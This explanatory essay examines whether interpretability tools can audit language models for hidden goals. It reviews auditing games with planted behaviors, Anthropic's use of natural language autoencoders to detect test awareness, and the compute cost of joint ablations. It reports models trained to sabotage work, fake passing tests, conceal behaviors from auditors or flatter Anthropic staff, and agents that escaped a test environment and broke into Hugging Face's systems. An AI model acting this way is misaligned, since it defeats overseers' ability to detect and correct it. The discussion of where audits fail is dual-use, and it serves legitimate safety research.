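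How much these tools helped depended on how the models had been trained. Among models with the milder training against confession, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% if the model had learned its behavior from documents, and changed it by less than a point if it had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points in one group and 3.8 in the other. Since the four groups are the same size, the overall average barely changed. But honesty steering lowered success rates enough to distort that average, partly because it made models admit to faults they didn't have. By the published averages, the other four tools raised the success rate by about three points, compared with 16 to 22 points for the three best behavioral tools.

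One model was skeptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs. With an SAE, it saw features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, asked the model about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two behavioral tools.

No white-box tool helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Simulated user messages revealed the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on the version that learned it from documents, because the simulated users often claimed to work at Anthropic. One likely reason for the difference is that the SAE, the logit lens and the oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts involved an Anthropic researcher asking for feedback, the components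 behind the behavior would have been inactive.

An auditor can also see relevant evidence without recognizing what it means. On the model that faked passing its tests, the SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent still asked generic coding questions and did not find the behavior.

### An audit that used only behavior

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor received these three versions and two harmless ones without knowing which were which. An automated agent had already tested all five, producing about 2,100 transcripts.

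The human auditor classified all five models correctly within two hours, giving each saboteur more than a 97% chance of being a saboteur and each harmless model less than a 50% chance. The agent's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged the important transcripts from the other two, but these were hard to find among thousands of others, many of which showed milder misbehavior. The auditor found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The audit succeeded without any explanation of the models' internals.

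### Reading a signal and explaining its effect

When internal evidence helped, it was always of order 1. The agents read features or activations, or steered the model along one direction, then tested their hypotheses by talking to the model. They did not ablate groups of components. But an activation can already contain the result of interactions among many components, so reading it can be enough for an audit even if explaining how it arose would require a higher order.

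A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, comes closer to using a group of features. It compares answers in which an auditing-game model withheld its behavior with answers in which the model confessed, and finds a repeatable set of features whose activity differed. But the analysis covered one layer and involved no interventions, so it doesn't show that an auditor would need the whole set or that the features interact.

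Detecting a signal can also require a lower interaction order than explaining its effect. If three redundant heads each carry a signal that a hidden goal is active, an auditor can detect the signal by reading any one of them, although their joint effect is of order 3 and the redundancy hides each head from single ablations.

An AND gate can have the opposite effect. In the model that praised Anthropic researchers, one feature might mean "this user works at Anthropic" and another "this user wants feedback". Neither is suspicious alone, and only their combination produces the biased praise. An auditor who reads the two features separately would learn what the model represents about the user but not how it will respond. If a later component stores the combination, reading that component would be enough, as long as the auditor uses a prompt that activates it.

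These successes show that auditors can find signals of some planted goals with an order-1 method. The audits didn't test whether the mechanisms behind those goals have a low interaction order, because auditors never had to predict the effects of joint ablations.

### Audits at different model sizes

None of these games varied only model size. Sheshadri and colleagues based their main results on the 70B Llama model and warn that the tools may perform differently on other models. They released Qwen 3 14B versions of their models, so other researchers can run the same audits at two sizes. But Llama and Qwen also differ in training data and design, so a difference in audit results would not show the effect of size alone.

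The Claude results are also hard to compare. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained NLAs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, but ran the hidden-motive game only on the Haiku 3.5 variant. The explanations became more informative during training in all three models. Anthropic doesn't publish these models' parameter counts, and the saboteurs came from a different model and had different goals.

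For a useful comparison, researchers would plant the same behavior in several sizes of one model family and give the same auditor the same tools. They would also have to check that the behavior is equally strong at each size, since a larger model might learn it better and so reveal it more often in ordinary conversation. Even then, a lower success rate on larger models could have causes other than interaction order, such as the SAE covering less of a larger model or the auditor being worse at questioning it.

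### How developers use interpretability on current models

Anthropic has also used NLAs to audit models without planted goals. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA texts suggested that the model represented the user as a non-native English speaker. This led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

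The main use has been to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested, because good behavior in a test is weaker evidence if the model knows about the test. When Anthropic tested whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, it found signs of this suspicion in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and less than 1% in conversations with users who had agreed to let their data be used for training.

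These percentages depend on how the researchers count. They read 50 random tokens from each response and flag the response if any of the 50 texts suggests awareness. If each text had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, they would flag about 5% of responses by mistake. The method can also miss awareness. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the method flagged fewer responses than the number in which Claude openly said it might be in a test, probably because 50 tokens are a small part of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions.

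The researchers also checked this with interventions. Adding a direction that represents being tested increased the measured awareness, and subtracting it lowered the measured awareness. This method treats awareness as a single direction in each layer, but the researchers changed every layer at once, so the result doesn't show whether changing one layer would have been enough. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's earlier work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet as a case where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

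In another experiment, an intervention at a single token changed the model's rhyme about half of the time. Opus 4.6 planned to end the rhyme with "rabbit", and the researchers edited the NLA's text to say "mouse", converted the edit into a direction and added it at that token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter more at another layer, or that the NLA may have reconstructed it imperfectly. If the plan is spread over several tokens, changing it reliably would require intervening on those tokens together, though their effects could still be additive.

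NLA texts can contain false statements, such as quotations that don't appear in the conversation. Researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring tokens and confirm them by other methods. Errors about a model's reasoning are much harder to catch than errors about the conversation, which are easy to check.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a broader change at Anthropic. The interpretability team used to mainly try to break models into components and explain how these interact. Over the past year, it has moved toward work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations and investigating the causes of misbehavior. One reason is that reading a model's written reasoning may become less reliable. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, and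 OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes evidence from inside the model more valuable, but the team now mostly looks for it without a full account of how components interact.

Some important investigations have reported no evidence from inside the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a personal blog post, notes that the 91-page report by the evaluation group METR never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". The investigators worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and could not query the main model involved.

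### What the audits contribute to risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior everywhere and has gone unnoticed. The alignment assessment is one of four lines of support for this claim, along with Anthropic's experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and its knowledge of how it trained the current models. The report names several limitations, including that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than Anthropic expects, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. A sudden change would make an audit of a smaller model a poor guide to a larger one.

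In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

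The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR did not repeat the audits. Anthropic could veto publication or redact passages, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. They judged the case for safety as a whole, so their review doesn't test any particular interpretability method.

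### Whether planted goals are representative

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise during ordinary training, which is a common objection to auditing games. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this about their own models, citing Minder and others, who found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model's internal representations. An agent that compared activations before and after fine-tuning could identify the subject of the training data much more accurately than one that only prompted the model. If a goal developed over the whole of training, there may be no earlier version of the model that differs from the final one in little besides that goal.

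The way researchers plant a goal can also restrict how the model stores it. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behavior with a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the model's weights. Each adapter had rank 64, so it could change the output of each weight matrix it modified in at most 64 independent directions, which is few compared with the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 3.3 70B's residual stream. Ordinary training has no such limit. A low rank doesn't guarantee a low interaction order, though, because changes in one layer can interact with those in another.

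The saboteurs were easier to catch because they sabotaged some unrelated coding tasks, although Treutlein and colleagues wanted them to sabotage only Anthropic's work. This gave the auditor more chances to notice. But even the harmless models in that game misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Compared with a released model, all three saboteurs would have stood out on the automated scores alone.

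There is also evidence that planted goals are not always easy to find. The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest group in AuditBench, the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. The hidden-motive version of Claude 3.5 Haiku is also less artificial than a narrow fine-tune, because it learned about the biases from documents mixed into its pretraining text and only later learned to act on them.

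The strongest evidence that the tools work beyond planted goals comes from unplanted behaviors, such as the language switching in Opus 4.6. Anthropic's automated testing agent, which found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, also found an unplanted tendency of Claude 4 models to drift into what Anthropic calls a "spiritual bliss" state. These cases show that audits can find unplanted behaviors, but none of those behaviors was a hidden goal. The cases also don't give a success rate, since nobody knows how many behaviors the audits missed.

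If goals from ordinary training are more diffuse than planted ones, auditors may need to examine more components, but not a higher interaction order. If the components' effects are additive, one direction that sums their activity could reveal the goal. None of these games included a comparison of joint and single ablations of the components behind a planted goal, so the interaction order is unknown even for the goals that auditors found.

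## What higher-order explanations would cost an audit

To explain a mechanism that involves interactions, auditors have to ablate components in groups, and the number of groups rises steeply with interaction order. Among 1,000 components there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. Going from pairs to triples multiplies the number of tests by about 333, while having ten times as many components multiplies the number of pairs by about 100. With n components, going from groups of k to groups of k + 1 multiplies the number of tests by (n − k)/(k + 1), so each step up in order multiplies the tests by more in a larger model.

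In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed about 1.7 seconds on one H100 GPU to ablate a set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and score the model on 120 multiple-choice history questions. The table uses that speed to convert the counts above into time, for the model's 1,024 heads and for a dictionary of a million learned features.

| Groups tested | Number among 1,024 heads | Time on one GPU | Number among a million features | Time on one GPU |
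|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single components | 1,024 | 29 minutes | 1 million | 20 days |
| Pairs | 523,776 | 10 days | 500 billion | 27,000 years |
| Triples | 178 million | 9.6 years | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 9 billion years |

A developer with 1,000 GPUs could test every triple of heads in three and a half days, so order 3 is feasible for heads, at least for one behavior on one set of prompts. Testing every group of four heads would take about two and a half years. Testing even the pairs among the million features would take 27 years.

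Auditors could limit their tests to the features active on a given prompt. In the largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token, which gives 27,495 pairs and about 2.1 million triples. At the same speed, testing one token's pairs would take 13 hours, and testing its triples would take six weeks. But this shortcut leaves out every inactive feature, including any that would become active as a backup.

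### Looking only for strong interactions

Most of these tests would find nothing if only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses this assumption, called sparsity, to find interactions among the words or sentences of a prompt. It masks many inputs at once, so each run gives information about many interactions.

SPEX describes the model's output as a sum of parity effects. Each effect belongs to a group of inputs, and its sign depends on whether an even or odd number of them are masked. Switching a chosen set of inputs between masked and unmasked changes the effect's sign only when the set contains an odd number of the group's members. SPEX repeats this with different sets and uses an error-correcting code to identify the group's members from the pattern of sign changes. The decoding works when one strong interaction dominates a set of measurements, which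 is why the interactions must be sparse.

If there are s strong interactions with at most d members each among n inputs, SPEX's computation grows roughly in proportion to s × d × n, compared with n^d for testing every group. For 200 interactions of up to three inputs among 1,000, these formulas give 600,000 and a billion. With 100 inputs, SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five inputs, although there are 75 million groups of five. Earlier methods that list interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while SPEX can handle about 1,000. Its explanations predicted the output on masked prompts up to 20% better than methods that score inputs singly. Kang and colleagues set the code for groups of about five or fewer because most of the interactions they found were smaller than that, so the search could miss a much larger group.

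ProxySPEX reaches the same accuracy with about a tenth of the runs, which made it three to five times faster overall. It adds a second assumption, called hierarchy, that a strong interaction among many inputs comes with strong interactions among subsets of them. Butler and colleagues checked this on a sentiment task and an image captioning task, using DistilBERT and CLIP, which are small by current standards. When they dropped one input from a strong interaction, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. To exploit the hierarchy, ProxySPEX fits a sum of many small decision trees to the results of random masking. Such trees build large interactions one input at a time.

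Butler and colleagues also applied the method to attention heads. They ablated 5,000 random subsets of the 96 heads in three neighboring layers of Llama-3.1-8B, which took about two and a half hours. The number of subsets was slightly more than the number of pairs of heads (4,560) and far less than the number of triples (142,880). They used the fitted interactions to decide which heads to keep. On new questions, the pruned models were more accurate than models pruned with a purely additive fit or with the best of 5,000 random choices. The result held for early, middle and late layers.

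Taking interactions into account therefore helps predict which heads a model can lose. The experiment doesn't show what order is needed, because Butler and colleagues did not compare fits limited to pairs with fits that include larger groups. Some of the interactions may also come from using accuracy as the output measure. A random subset leaves out about half of the heads, so the fit describes a badly damaged model, while an auditor would usually want to understand the intact one.

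### Why redundant groups are hard to find cheaply

Redundancy is a problem for any search that relies on hierarchy. A search that tested triples only where it had already found strong pairs would miss three redundant copies, because they have only a triple term.

ProxySPEX measures hierarchy with parity effects instead of ablation terms, and the assumption formally holds under that measure. The damage from losing k redundant copies splits into 2^k equal parity effects, one for each subset of the group, including the empty one. With three copies, each effect is 1/8 of the damage, so the pairs are as strong as the triple. But each added copy halves the effects, and with ten copies each is 1/1,024 of the damage, which ordinary noise could easily hide.

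The number of useful runs falls in the same way. If each head has a 50% chance of being ablated, all three copies are ablated in about 625 of 5,000 runs, but all ten copies are ablated in only about five. Ablating 90% of the heads each time would remove all ten copies in about 35% of the runs, but it would also destroy most of the model's other abilities.

Auditors who already know something about the mechanism can use methods that take less compute. If they know a set of heads, conditional co-ablation can search for its backups with about two runs per head, which takes under an hour for Llama-3.1-8B at the speed above. Denoising also takes little compute, because it can detect redundant copies one at a time. But both methods need a prompt that triggers the behavior, and auditors looking for an unknown goal don't have one.

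### Worst-case results on circuit discovery

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many versions of the problem, a better algorithm is very unlikely to make these searches fast in general. They studied multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up a transformer's MLP layers, and treated each neuron as a component.

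Several of the problems are NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds a solution in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Can a circuit of at most u neurons reproduce the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Can such a circuit reproduce the output on every input? | In a class thought to be harder still |
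| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Does the output on one input survive the loss of any k neurons from a chosen group? | coNP-complete, but manageable for small groups |
| Which circuit reproduces the output on one input and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Easy |

The first three problems stay hard for shallow networks, and finding an approximately smallest set is also hard. The fourth problem, testing for redundancy, is coNP-complete. One counterexample proves that the answer is no, but there is no known short proof that works for every yes. If the chosen group has only 20 neurons, though, auditors can test all 1,048,576 subsets, however large the rest of the network is.

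The last problem is easy because a search can remove neurons in a fixed order until the output changes. With 1,000 neurons, binary search finds such a point in about ten tests. Only one neuron in the resulting circuit is certain to be necessary, and many of the others may not be. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to this easier problem, which would explain why it often returns interesting circuits that are not minimal.

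These worst-case results imply that no fast algorithm works for every network (unless a famous conjecture is false), but trained language models may not be among the hard cases. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) makes the same point about training. Deciding whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a set of examples is NP-complete, but that doesn't make every practical training problem hard. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating the NP-complete problems into logic puzzles for which good solvers exist. They also think the evidence so far counts against trained networks having a structure that makes these problems easy.

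The comparison between training and circuit discovery is less reassuring because failures in circuit discovery can be harder to notice. Researchers can tell that training has failed because the loss stays high, but a circuit can still pass its faithfulness test when the search has missed a redundant component.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) used verification software to find circuits in small image classifiers. Each circuit's output provably stays close to the full model's on every input within a set distance of the test images. For the CIFAR-10 image dataset, finding a circuit this way took about 50 minutes, compared with 0.23 seconds when they tested only sample images. The circuits found from samples were nearly as large, but only 46.5% of them met the stricter standard. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification software still can't handle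 state-of-the-art models well.

Single ablations can also make useless components look essential. Suppose a circuit that should output x₂ has three components, which carry x₂, x₁ and x₁, and its output is on when an odd number of them are on. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so removing one of them breaks the circuit but removing both does not. If a broken circuit counts as damage of 1, the pair term is the damage from removing both copies minus the damage from removing each alone, or 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

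Removing one component at a time is enough to reach a circuit with no removable groups, provided that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Language models can violate this condition. In GPT-2 small, for example, adding a negative name mover to a circuit lowers the score of the correct name.

### Finding a goal, explaining it and ruling one out

How much of this work an audit requires depends on what it is meant to establish. Finding a suspected goal may take only one readable signal, as it did in some of the planted-goal audits. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, adds almost no computation to an ordinary run, regardless of the mechanism's interaction order.

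Explaining how the goal works requires predictions about joint ablations, but only for the components involved. For 20 heads, there are 1,350 single heads, pairs and triples, which would take 38 minutes at the speed above. All possible combinations would take three weeks on one GPU. These figures don't depend on the size of the model, but they assume that the 20 heads include every backup.

To show that a model has no hidden goal, auditors need a complete explanation of its behavior, and they have no suspected components to start from. Ablating one component at a time can miss redundant components and dormant backups, but ablating enough components together could reveal both.

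Raising the interaction order cannot reveal a goal that the test prompts never trigger. If a feature is zero on every test prompt, even when other components are ablated, setting it to zero changes nothing, so every interaction term that includes it is zero. Auditors could measure every term on those prompts and still learn nothing about what the feature does on others. Even a much smaller change in the inputs can matter. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing a concept's examples with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

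There is a similar asymmetry in security research. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists several properties that must hold for every input and are coNP-complete to check. A single bad input is enough to disprove such a property, but confirming it may require an enormous search.

Outside auditors also need access to the model. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check, or if the claim is stronger than the evidence supports. It distinguishes behavioral access from "grey-box" access to activations or gradients, which developers usually grant under a confidentiality agreement. Reading activations could be enough to find a goal, but joint ablations also require permission to change them many thousands of times. METR's reviewers worked from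 Anthropic's written report and could neither read nor change activations.

### How much understanding assurance requires

Researchers disagree about whether safety requires a complete explanation. *Ambitious* interpretability, as Leo Gao described it in 2025, aims to reverse-engineer the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* summarizes the argument that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures or deception. Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers, accepts that current tools fall far short. He proposes starting with loose tests of whether explanations predict the effects of interventions, then tightening the tests as methods improve. This position depends on interaction order more than the others do, because a complete explanation has to predict the effect of every joint ablation.

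Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Developers can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error. Blocking all of them would require evidence that none remain, which presents the same difficulty as showing that a model has no hidden goal.

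Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse engineering in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which describes the team's new approach, recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety and trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning. An auditor who followed this advice would test pairs and triples only after simpler methods had failed.

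One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. Yogesh's 2026 reply, *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, argues that measuring progress on tasks displaces work on understanding, because interpretability methods take extra work but must compete with methods that use only inputs and outputs, so only work that scores well survives. Yogesh's example is natural language autoencoders, which can invent explanations and don't show which part of an activation an explanation came from. This is a fair criticism of them as explanations, but they did help an agent win the hidden-motive game more often, so they can be useful for finding a goal.

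Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, doubts that any current approach can give strong assurance. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that researchers rightly point out the flaws of behavioral tests but overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. One is that researchers who find no sign of deception may have missed it, and it is unclear whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule it out.

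A commenter replied that if developers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part. This proposal has merit because it replaces a search with a single joint ablation. In a dictionary of a million features, the ablation would remove the 1,000 unexplained features and every interaction that involves them. But the remaining 999,000 features still have about 499 billion pairs, and a harmful goal could arise from a combination of features that each look harmless. Another participant shared this worry, saying it is unclear what might emerge "from combining many things that individually make sense". A further objection was that existing explanations account for perhaps 20% to 50% of the small parts of models they cover.

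Nanda still considers interpretability worth pursuing as one safeguard among several, and told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that probes are simple, boring and effective. Nanda is also unsure what would happen if large numbers of AI systems did interpretability research, since they might inspect every feature in detail. Checking every pair among a million features would take about half a trillion inspections, compared with a million for checking each feature alone.

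### What would follow from each trend

Suppose explaining a behavior in a small model requires every pairwise interaction among 100 components. In a larger model, the circuit might grow to 1,000 components, the interaction order needed might rise to 3, or both might happen.

| What rises | Groups of the highest order to test | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4,950 | None |
| Only circuit size | 499,500 | 101-fold |
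| Only interaction order | 161,700 | 33-fold |
| Both | 166,167,000 | 33,600-fold |

In this example, circuit growth alone adds more work to the audit than a rise in order alone. The rise in order would add more if the small model's circuit had more than about 300 components.

If neither rises, methods that work on small models have a good chance of working on large ones, and the ambitious program looks most realistic. Finding the right components would still take longer, because a larger model has more to search through.

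If circuits grow but interaction order does not, explanations get longer, but auditors could keep using single and pair ablations. These tests are independent of one another, so more GPUs or automated researchers could handle much of the extra work.

If interaction order rose with model size, results from small models would be a less reliable guide to larger ones, because an explanation that predicted ablations well at one size could fail at the next. Auditors would then have to check joint ablations at every size. A rise caused by longer chains would be easier to deal with than one caused by more redundant copies, which single ablations and random masking both tend to miss.

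The case for ambitious interpretability therefore depends on interaction order staying low, or on the strong interactions being few and easy to find. Nanda's doubts don't depend on order in the same way, because even if neither order nor circuit size rises, auditors can't rule out a goal that none of their prompts trigger.
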